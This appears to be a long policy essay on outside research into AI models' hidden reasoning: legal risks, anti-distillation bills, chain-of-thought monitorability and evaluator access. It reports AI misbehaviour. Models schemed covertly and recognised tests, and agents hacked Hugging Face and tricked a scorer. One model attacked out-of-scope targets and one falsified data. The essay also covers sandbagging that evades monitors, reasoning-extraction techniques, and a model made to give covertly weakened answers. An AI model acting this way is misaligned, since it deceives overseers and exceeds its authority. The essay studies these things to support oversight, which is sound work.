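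Bypassing a technical barrier is legally riskier than breaking an agreement. In a 1970 case, photographers took aerial pictures of a DuPont plant under construction. The flight broke no law, but the court still treated the photography as improper. The Eleventh Circuit drew on that reasoning in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), where the defendants' bot had collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Anyone could look up a single quote for free, but the court held that taking so many by bot could still be improper.

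The insurance case depended on the scale of the collection, so it mostly threatens competitors. The DuPont case should worry a lone researcher more, because the photographers did not need to collect anything in bulk. They also photographed a plant that was still open to the sky, whereas someone who extracts encrypted reasoning gets past a barrier the owner put up. The statute has no general exception for research.

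No court has applied these cases to hidden reasoning. One recent lawsuit claimed that jailbreaking was trade secret misappropriation, but it settled before a ruling, and Sokhansanj reports that observers thought the claim highly questionable. According to Legal Layer, the EU's Trade Secrets Directive permits reverse engineering but allows contracts to prohibit it, which could matter to the members of the August team who worked in Germany.

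### One researcher and bulk collection

A subscriber who gets a model to reveal one passage of reasoning threatens almost none of the providers' interests. Nobody can train a competitive model on a single passage, and any dangerous detail in it reaches only one person.

The own-block case is also harmless at the scale of Green's 80 trials, but a researcher can scale up cheaply. Panfilov and colleagues estimate that recovering 10,000 reasoning traces would have cost about $720, and the mathematics experiment used 10,000 prompts. One researcher with a small grant could therefore have built a useful training set. If the researcher had released it, competitors could have used it without extracting anything themselves.

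A researcher who publishes a technique for probing hidden reasoning also gives it to competitors, who can repeat it at any scale until the provider fixes the flaw. Coordinated disclosure handles that risk better than a ban, because the provider has to learn about the flaw to fix it.

The public-log team collected in bulk, decoding more than twice as many blocks as the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. Google complained of a campaign of just over 100,000 requests against its Gemini model and called it intellectual property theft, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Blocks and requests are different units, but a rule based on volume alone would class the team with the distillers. Unlike them, the team then warned the providers, and it did not report training a rival model.

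Volume per account is no better as a test, because Anthropic's figures for the three Chinese companies work out to about 700 exchanges per account, which one researcher could run by script in a day. Anthropic recognized the campaigns by their coordination, with similar prompts arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. The provider can see that pattern in its records, but a judge or a university ethics board would need the provider's help to check it.

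Anthropic also has a reason to distrust people who say they are researchers. It reports that distillers most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programs for education, security research and startups, and it has tightened the checks on all three programs.

Better technical defenses weaken the case for a ban. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If outsiders fail against the newer model as often as OpenAI's testers did, forbidding researchers to try adds little protection against copying. But outsiders can't check the 0.2% figure without attempting extraction, which OpenAI's terms forbid.

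### Government measures against model extraction

American officials have mostly accepted the providers' account of copying. On April 23 the White House science office issued a memorandum on the subject, NSTM-4. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* summarizes its main charge, that foreign entities based mainly in China use networks of proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract the abilities of American models. Michael Kratsios, who signed the memorandum, has also said that legitimate distillation plays a vital role in open AI development. His statement reassures companies that build smaller models but does not help people who study hidden reasoning.

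The main bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. It would create a public list of foreign entities that carry out "model extraction attacks" and authorize sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 in April, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) called for its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

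As introduced, the bill defines a model extraction attack as taking a closed model's capabilities without authorization in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The person must also do one of the following:

- get around technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials; or
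- break a term that specifically forbids using the model to train or improve another one.

Someone who only reads the reasoning falls outside this definition. A German university lab that extracted reasoning without permission and used it to train a small program for spotting deception would probably fall within it. The bill's "entities of concern" include any foreign person who carries out such an attack on an American company's model, so the bill reaches beyond China and Russia. An American lab doing the same work would not be covered. Officials could also infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of requests, which could count against a foreign team that repeats the August team's work.

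The bill's exclusion covers training that follows the provider's terms or has the owner's permission. The bill's opening section calls such authorized training "a legitimate research method". The provider therefore decides how much research that trains a model the exclusion covers.

Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, objects that terms of service vary between companies, change often and forbid some harmless conduct. Maldonado proposes penalizing deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and adding safe harbors for academic research and legitimate security testing. The narrower definition might help researchers more than the safe harbors, because a lab using its own accounts under its own name would not need an exception.

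A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, is milder. Johnson (2026) reported in October, in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that it would direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to develop voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. These standards would not punish researchers, but providers might build them into the filters they use to decide which accounts to suspend. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack. If its definition covered every attempt to extract reasoning, those filters would flag researchers as well as competitors.

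## What hidden reasoning shows an outside researcher

A filter that blocks researchers as well as competitors does harm only if the researchers would have learned something important. The argument for protection therefore depends first on the premise that hidden reasoning contains safety evidence outsiders cannot get any other way. People with access have found such evidence, including signs that a model knew it was breaking a rule. But the newest models write down less of their reasoning, and outsiders can answer many questions without reading it.

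### Why a model writes down what its answer hides

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be revealing. The first is that models cannot do some hard tasks without writing out their reasoning. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which produce each token by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can reach an earlier one only if the model writes it as a token and then reads it, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. The second reason is that models often reason in writing even when they don't need to. This habit is less reliable because further training could remove it.

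Hidden reasoning can also be candid, because developers usually avoid training it to look good. Training would penalize a model for stating a plan to cheat in its answer, but usually not for stating one in its reasoning.

The paper concedes that this argument has limits. The argument shows that some of the reasoning must be in the text, but the model could write down the harmless part and leave out the rest. Some dangerous acts may also take too little reasoning to leave a trace.

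### What people with access have found

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or failing a test on purpose. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tested the two models on 26 evaluations with more than 180 simulated environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

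Someone who saw only the models' actions would have called this a near-complete success. But in their reasoning, the models often wrote that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the team altered the reasoning to strengthen that belief, and more common when the team removed it. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models believing they were being tested. The team also found strange English in the reasoning, with words like "overshadow" and "illusions" used where they made no obvious sense.

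Reasoning was also useful after a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face over several days, coordinating on an unauthorized message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three investigators learned in six days at OpenAI. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third, Greenblatt, was from Redwood Research. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and they then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it.

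Records of the agents' actions could establish most of that. The investigators used the reasoning to study whether the agents knew their conduct was unwanted and how they thought about deceiving people. In a thread archived by The Code, one investigator wrote that the team got "a pretty good aggregate understanding" of such questions, but expected this work to get harder. The answers affect the remedy, because clearer instructions would help an agent that misread them but not one that understood and ignored them.

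OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar result from the UK AI Security Institute. The institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often asked the user for permission first. Sometimes it received only automated messages and went ahead anyway. In some of those cases, its raw reasoning showed that it had recognized the messages as automated, though a transcript of its actions alone would have looked like a misunderstanding.

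Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the exercise was a simulation, and the institute could not tell how much this influenced Astra's actions.

### What the summaries got wrong

Unlike all these investigators, Panfilov and colleagues worked without the provider's cooperation. While recovering reasoning for their security research, they noticed that some reasoning summaries were misleading. One example is a geometry problem from AIME 2025, an American high school mathematics contest. The summary showed Claude Opus 4.8 working through the problem methodically, but in the recovered text, Opus recognized a contest problem and stated the correct answer, 60, before solving anything. Researchers use such contests to measure how well models reason, but a correct answer doesn't show reasoning ability if the model remembered it.

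This example doesn't show how often summaries are unfaithful, because the paper refers to a "considerable number" of them without counting. Its closest analysis covered 18 traces from Opus and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol. In 9 of the Opus traces, the model stated the answer before deriving it. The summaries of those 9 were more faithful than the paper's main text suggests, since 8 of them also gave the answer early. The ninth changed "Let me verify by computing" to "Let me set up coordinates", which made a check look like a derivation.

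The other faults look like carelessness. One summary presented a guess the model had abandoned as a definite value. Another, from GPT-5.6 Sol, covered only how to format the answer and left out all the mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues think a weaker model may have struggled to summarize a stronger one's reasoning, which is plausible.

The team also found barely readable reasoning. While trying to repair a faulty operating system, GPT-5 wrote "Time soared" and "Given the marinade gloom" among its technical notes. Schoen and colleagues had reported similar language from inside OpenAI a year earlier, but Panfilov and colleagues believe theirs is the first fully independent report of such behavior outside evaluations. Their finding is probably the best evidence for the premise, because customers could not have used the model's answers and summaries to check the earlier report.

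### Whether the reasoning drives the answer

A model's reasoning can be readable and still leave out what determined its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

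The text can also be wrong about how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that calculated one side of a triangle as 16 instead of 13, then used 13 in the next step without mentioning a correction. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) reviews evidence that a model's internal state often contains a decisive part of the computation before the text shows it.

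Later experiments with hints are more encouraging, though they also show how much models differ. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the share of cases in which a model's reasoning admitted the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared reasoning with answers in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models:

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
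| --- | --- |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read the reasoning would have caught nearly nine in ten of these cases, compared with about a third for someone who read only the answers.

Hints are also easy for a model to leave out of its written reasoning, because it can follow one without working anything out. The argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* implies that long plans should be harder to leave out.

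An admission in a model's reasoning is much better evidence than the absence of one. Researchers can use the reasoning to show that a model recognized a test or considered deceiving someone, but they cannot use the lack of such statements to show that a model is safe. They can also study when the reasoning misrepresents how the model reached its answer, which requires reading it. Outsiders could repeat Anthropic's experiment on Claude 3.7 Sonnet because that model showed its full thinking, but they could not repeat it on later Claude models.

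### How informative the newest models are

The best recent measurements are OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. A second model, the monitor, tried to work out what Astra had done from its reasoning, its actions or both. Monitors that saw the reasoning still did substantially better overall than monitors that saw only actions. But Astra's reasoning revealed less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because Astra wrote less of it and sometimes almost none. Most of the gap between the two models closed when OpenAI compared longer passages of similar length.

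Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly.

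A model that can do this on request will not necessarily do it to deceive anyone. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside ordinary, unrelated text. The greater risk is that models need written reasoning for fewer tasks, and OpenAI says Astra can do far more without it than earlier models could.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) found that the other leading providers had also reported difficulties. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than an earlier version. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its past models, but still legible and informative.

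This decline weakens the case for access in one way, since there is less to read. It also makes independent measurement more urgent, because nearly all the evidence of the decline comes from the companies whose models show it. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing unflattering numbers, but Davies and Bearman point out that outsiders cannot reproduce such scores without the reasoning itself.

### Text that outsiders cannot check

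A researcher who extracts a model's hidden reasoning has no original to compare it with. The length of the text the August team extracted matched the providers' token counts, which suggests that no long passage is missing but doesn't prove that the wording is accurate.

Some findings are less likely than others to be transcription errors. Most of the passwords and other sensitive items the team recovered from real users' blocks also appeared in the visible part of the same logs, and a model transcribing a block could hardly have invented matching ones by chance. An answer at the start of a trace is also fairly solid evidence, especially if it appears in many traces. The change from "verify" to "set up coordinates" is much weaker evidence, because it depends on the exact wording of one sentence.

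Extraction is therefore good enough for finding out what the reasoning contains, but poor for close reading. A single extracted quotation is a bad basis for accusing a company of something. The provider could settle such a dispute by comparing the recovered text with the original.

### What open-weight models can replace

The 12-model study shows that outsiders can learn a lot from open-weight models, whose reasoning is not hidden. They can test whether the reasoning mentions the hints the model used, whether a monitor detects deception, and which kinds of training make reasoning less honest. Extracting hidden reasoning adds little to research on general questions like these.

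But the range in *Lie to Me*, from about 40% to 90%, is a reason not to judge one model by another. Panfilov and colleagues also found that closed models reason far more briefly than open-weight ones. On the same set of problems, the median was 1,100 tokens for Opus 4.8 and 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 5,700 to 25,400 for six open-weight models. So a researcher has to read Astra's own reasoning to find out whether it has become less informative.

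The team also used recovered text to study Kimi K3, an open-weight model. When they started its reasoning with a few words from Opus, its later reasoning and its answers became more like Claude's. The experiment was exploratory and does not prove Anthropic's accusation that Kimi's maker, Moonshot AI, distilled Claude, but it gives outsiders a way to investigate the accusation without relying on Anthropic's account records.

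### What behavior shows by itself

Much safety research doesn't require access to a model's hidden reasoning. Apollo gave models a simulated research task and counted how often they falsified data. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning but could still count the runs in which the model falsified data.

OpenAI's tests also support studying behavior. OpenAI found that a monitor given only a model's actions would usually have enough evidence to flag highly destructive ones. In its sabotage tests, monitors given actions did much better than monitors given only reasoning.

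Astra's low rate of falsification could mean that it is more honest or that it recognized the test. Apollo examined Astra's reasoning and found mentions of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not treat the low rate as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Apollo could not read Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra's awareness of testing with GPT-5.5's instead.

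Behavior is also not enough to detect deliberate underperformance, since a model that fails on purpose can look exactly like one that lacks the skill. Reading the model's reasoning only partly solves this, because Astra could underperform without alerting specialized monitors when OpenAI told it to. Outsiders can still investigate whether models underperform without being told to, and the reasoning is often the best available clue.

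### The case for more readers

Panfilov and colleagues argue that, considering safety but not distillation, providers should probably let users read unedited reasoning. Oversight would then come from a broad public instead of a few safety researchers, which they call "pluralistic monitoring". They also suggest that providers consider ending encryption for older models.

Outside researchers are useful mainly because they ask different questions than a provider does. The August team found misleading summaries, contest answers that a model had memorized, and secrets that a provider's own design had left in customers' logs, all of which a provider has less reason to look for. Having more readers would not necessarily catch more misbehavior. OpenAI already runs automated monitors over all of Astra's tool use, which is far more text than volunteers could read, and most users would probably ignore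 the reasoning unless something had gone wrong.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* considers showing reasoning to users but makes no recommendation, because complaints could push companies to train the reasoning to look good. The proposal for older models partly avoids that problem because their training is finished, though a company might still train the next model's reasoning to look good to avoid the same embarrassment. Rivals would also gain less from an older model's reasoning. But older models would not show a recent decline like Astra's.

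### What each kind of probing can show

Among outside researchers, a subscriber who asks a model for its reasoning learns the least. The model may make up its reply, so the reply is better evidence about the model's refusals than about its reasoning.

Researchers can learn some things from their own encrypted blocks without extracting any text, such as how much a model reasons. OpenAI says Astra reasons much more briefly than GPT-5.6 Sol at the medium setting, and customers can check this against the token counts on their bills. To test whether the reasoning is faithful, researchers have to extract it, and can then vary a question, add a hint and compare the results, as Anthropic did.

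Public logs record models doing ordinary work for people who were not testing them, so they provide evidence that controlled tests cannot. This evidence is especially useful when a model mentions evaluation in half of its test samples. A competitor could recover the same text but has no reason to publish what it learns about safety.

The public-log team also opened strangers' private data to get this evidence. Researchers could avoid much of that by asking people to donate their logs. Donors could agree to have their own reasoning blocks decoded, but they could not waive the provider's terms.

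## Whether the bans deter research, and access by permission

Anyone who extracts hidden reasoning without permission probably breaks the provider's terms, but the terms hold back research only if people obey them. AI researchers have lost accounts, and some say they choose safer projects as a result. Yet researchers keep publishing ways to break AI models. Providers also let a few outsiders read hidden reasoning, including a great deal that nobody could extract, but those outsiders cannot publish all of it.

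### Suspended accounts

In March 2024, 23 researchers wrote *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, drawing on their own experience of testing AI systems and on informal talks with colleagues. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during research in the public interest, Midjourney most often. The paper omits most of the details to keep the affected researchers anonymous, so readers cannot tell how many accounts the companies suspended or what those researchers had done.

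In one documented case, Midjourney banned an artist during a study of visual plagiarism. It gave no refunds, so repeated suspensions soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars, and it also blocked credit cards and email addresses. A university lab may have more to lose, because its other projects can depend on the same account.

The 23 researchers also compared the policies of seven AI companies. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement actions, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta ran bug bounties, and some companies promised not to sue people who followed the rules. But those promises mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone's account, and left out jailbreaks. Anthropic and Meta also kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher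 had acted in good faith.

OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the paper, although the researchers still found its scope ambiguous. That change might help someone who had not asked permission first, but Anthropic and Google have since adopted terms that allow jailbreaks only with permission or inside the company's own programs.

### What researchers do differently

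Few of the effects that *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* describes involve giving up research altogether. Many researchers wait for someone else to go first and then copy that person's methods. They may test only text prompts because testing images or tool use could draw more attention. Some share results with only a few friends because they don't know what they are allowed to publish.

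Many also worked on Meta's Llama 2, which they could run on their own computers with no account to lose. The equivalent for hidden reasoning is to study only open-weight models. Researchers may do this because they fear losing an account or because they prefer text that is free and complete, and the published paper would look the same in either case.

Deterred work is hard to count because a study that nobody started leaves no record, and a study moved to another model looks like an ordinary study of that model. The 23 researchers admit that their sample leaves out people who were deterred, since everyone in it had chosen to do safety research. They were also arguing for a safe harbor, which gave them a reason to emphasize the obstacles.

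Better evidence could come from asking researchers who use only open-weight models whether they had planned to test a closed one, and what changed their minds. It could also come from checking whether the share of published jailbreak research that targets OpenAI's models rose after the company widened its safe harbor. That share should have risen if fear of OpenAI had been deterring researchers, although its models were already a favorite target because so many people used them.

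The evidence that researchers fear lawsuits is weaker than the evidence that they fear suspension. The paper's examples of companies threatening or suing researchers come from computer security and social media. Its closest example from generative AI is OpenAI's attempt to get The New York Times's copyright lawsuit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The Times was the plaintiff and had lawyers to answer the allegation, but a graduate student planning similar prompts might still take it as a warning.

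Many researchers have carried on regardless. The same paper cites more than a dozen published attacks on AI models that companies had already released, and describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. In 2026 Green, the August team and Xint all published work on hidden reasoning without reporting any penalty. The terms may well discourage people whose projects would need months of uninterrupted access, but that is a guess based on what those people stand to lose.

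### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. If users asked for help developing frontier language models, the model would give deliberately weaker answers without telling them. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic disclosed this restriction in one paragraph of a 319-page system card, the document that describes a model's safety testing. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

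The system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, gives examples of the affected requests, such as help with building the software and computing systems used to train large models. Anthropic could weaken the answers by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. Its limits on cybersecurity, biology and distillation, by contrast, were visible to users.

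AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Critics also worried that academics would no longer be able to benchmark the model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. This is the most serious objection for research, because if a model may be underperforming by design, a researcher can't tell whether a low score reflects its ability or the hidden restriction.

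Anthropic apologized the next day and told WIRED it would make the restriction visible. Flagged requests would go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user would see a notice every time. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said an invisible safeguard could be narrower, which let it release the model quickly with few false alarms. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this kind of refusal entirely.

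The dispute counts against the idea that AI companies have frightened researchers into silence. People who depended on Claude for their work criticized Anthropic under their own names, and the company changed course in about a day. But they were complaining about a published document, which breaks no terms of service. They also knew about the restriction only because Anthropic disclosed it in the system card. Otherwise, outsiders would have had to notice slightly worse answers to about three requests in every 10,000.

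### Ways to get permission

Researchers can ask for permission in several ways, but most do not give access to hidden reasoning. Some companies run researcher programs that may offer free credits or deeper access to a model. In 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* described applicants who never heard back and a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. Anthropic's program for security researchers has since become harder to enter because of distillers.

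OpenAI uses identity checks, like the one Green went through, to decide who may use a model for security work. Anthropic restricted access further for Claude Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5 but without its hard limits. TechSpot reported that Anthropic gave Mythos only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, plus selected biology researchers, and planned a wider program of trusted access. Someone could easily have permission to do dangerous work with a model but not to read its reasoning.

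Bug bounties come closer to permitting this research. The companies have treated hidden reasoning inconsistently, since Anthropic saw no security implications in Green's results, while OpenAI paid Xint for extracting reasoning. But a bounty pays people to report a flaw, which the company then fixes, so Xint lost its way of reading the text. A researcher who wanted to measure how often reasoning summaries mislead people would have to leave the flaw unreported until the study was finished, which conflicts with the duty to report it promptly.

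Government institutes can get a model's raw reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, had access to GPT-6 Astra's. The institute also works with METR, which advises the European Union's AI Office and has carried out trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

Outside evaluators such as METR have had the most access to hidden reasoning. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to posts collected in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then chose which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over its public report.

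Some people who do not work for the providers already have some of the evidence that outsiders want, but much less of it reaches anyone else. After METR evaluated GPT-5 for OpenAI, Sato, who worked with METR on the evaluation, explained that they had redacted material including "some longer reasoning trace extracts". Sato said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions, but readers have to trust METR on this because they cannot read those extracts and interpret them for themselves.

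### METR at Anthropic

The best-documented example of access by permission is METR's work at Anthropic this autumn. METR mostly studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not hidden reasoning, but the work shows what a provider will allow when it is trying to be open.

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees had company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools.

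According to Neely's *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in categories it defined beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Anthropic decides what belongs in each category, which Neely points out is a weakness.

The first big test came three weeks later, when METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR worked. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the project, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic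 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could speed up other developers. The terms let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It could therefore publish a table of the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was slowing the research down.

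METR says Anthropic could remove any non-public information, which is a broader redaction right than Neely describes. METR had begun the work two months before the October announcement, so the two accounts may be describing different agreements. Either way, a rule against vetoes is less useful when the company can remove most of the important evidence.

METR also learned something that probing from outside could not have shown. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. By METR's calculation, one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of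 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had publicly criticized Anthropic before, writing in May that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed to provide much evidence about risk. Anthropic later gave METR more access, so this criticism did not end the relationship.

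But the relationship still gives Anthropic a lot of control. Partway through the autumn project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models, before METR had reached any conclusion. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. Even an honest evaluator may therefore save its objections for the redactions it minds most.

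### How much access an auditor needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels to describe how far people can rely on an outside assessment. Three of its many authors were at METR.

- At level 1, which they considered the peak of practice in January, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- At level 2 they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. The paper recommends this as a near-term goal for the leading companies.
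- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company was deceiving them about anything important.

METR's autumn project looks like a partial version of level 2. METR had interviews and a great deal of private data, but Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power, the check that Anthropic dropped. They call for waiting periods when people move between auditors and AI companies. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work, which is sensible but less than Brundage and colleagues call for.

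Brundage and colleagues also recommend "targeted safe harbors" for people who do good-faith safety research and auditing, provided they follow established best practices. They do not treat auditing as a replacement for protecting other researchers.

An auditor is most useful when there is an agreed standard to check a company against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no such standard for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies do not make claims about this risk that anyone can cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. She wants the evidence to be public because safety standards cannot develop if everyone must rely on someone else's opaque judgment.

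METR's redactions illustrate her concern. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that people at both organizations were uncertain about it. Outside readers would be most useful for evidence like this. Hidden reasoning is ambiguous too, since two careful people can read "Let me verify by computing" and disagree about whether the model had already reached its answer.

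### Permission compared with independent probing

People with permission get much better evidence. They can read the original reasoning instead of a recovered copy, and they can test models the public has never used. They could also, without breaking any rules, check OpenAI's figure for how rarely extraction now succeeds.

Independent researchers have more freedom to choose what to ask and what to publish. A provider can suspend their accounts, but it cannot narrow the study halfway through or delete the evidence from the paper. This freedom is especially valuable for subjects that could embarrass the provider, such as misleading summaries, and less so for measurements that the provider and an evaluator both want, such as the extraction rate.

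Permission also reaches very few people. In October, Anthropic named METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. Six METR staff had employee-like access. Even a much larger program could leave out most university researchers, especially those outside the countries where the large AI companies have offices. Each additional person with access to unreleased models and training details is another possible source of a leak, so providers have good reason to limit the number.

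Evaluators are attractive targets because they hold secrets from several companies. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes nobody got sensitive information in either incident, but it called both near-misses.

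An independent researcher usually holds far less data, but may have no security staff. Despite its precautions, even the August team printed most of several users' keys. Access by permission is probably safer for strangers' data, provided the evaluator does not need to copy it. A provider could even do that part of the August team's work itself. It can decrypt its own reasoning blocks, so it could scan the ones people have posted online and warn the account holders without any outsider reading them.

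Permission could therefore replace the most independent work in the public-log case, if providers were willing to run such scans and let an evaluator check the results. Permission also deals well with the competitor, because a provider can refuse it access. A subscriber who wants to ask a chatbot one question will never apply for permission and has little need to.

Access by permission works worst in the own-block case. Green was following up an error message and had no proposal to submit beforehand. A program that approved projects in advance would have had little reason to choose his, since even the finished results did not impress Anthropic.

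## What counts as good-faith research

Nobody approved Green's project in advance, so a safe harbor for work like his needs another way to tell honest research from abuse. Security researchers already have a good-faith standard, which the US government defines in the copyright exemption for security research and in the Justice Department's 2022 policy on charging computer crimes. Both definitions are about security flaws, but much of what researchers want to learn from hidden reasoning has little to do with security.

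### Two versions of one definition

The exemption's current wording is in the Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024). The charging policy is in the Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a section of its manual for federal prosecutors. The department took its definition from a 2021 recommendation by the Register of Copyrights, but the two texts differ:

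| | Copyright exemption | Charging policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the researcher accesses | A computer program, on a lawfully acquired device or with the authorization of the system's owner or operator | A computer |
| Purpose | Solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability" | The same |
| Care | An "environment designed to avoid any harm" to people | A "manner designed to avoid any harm" to people |
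| Use of the results | Primarily to promote the "security or safety" of that class of devices or machines, or of their users | The same, but online services count too |
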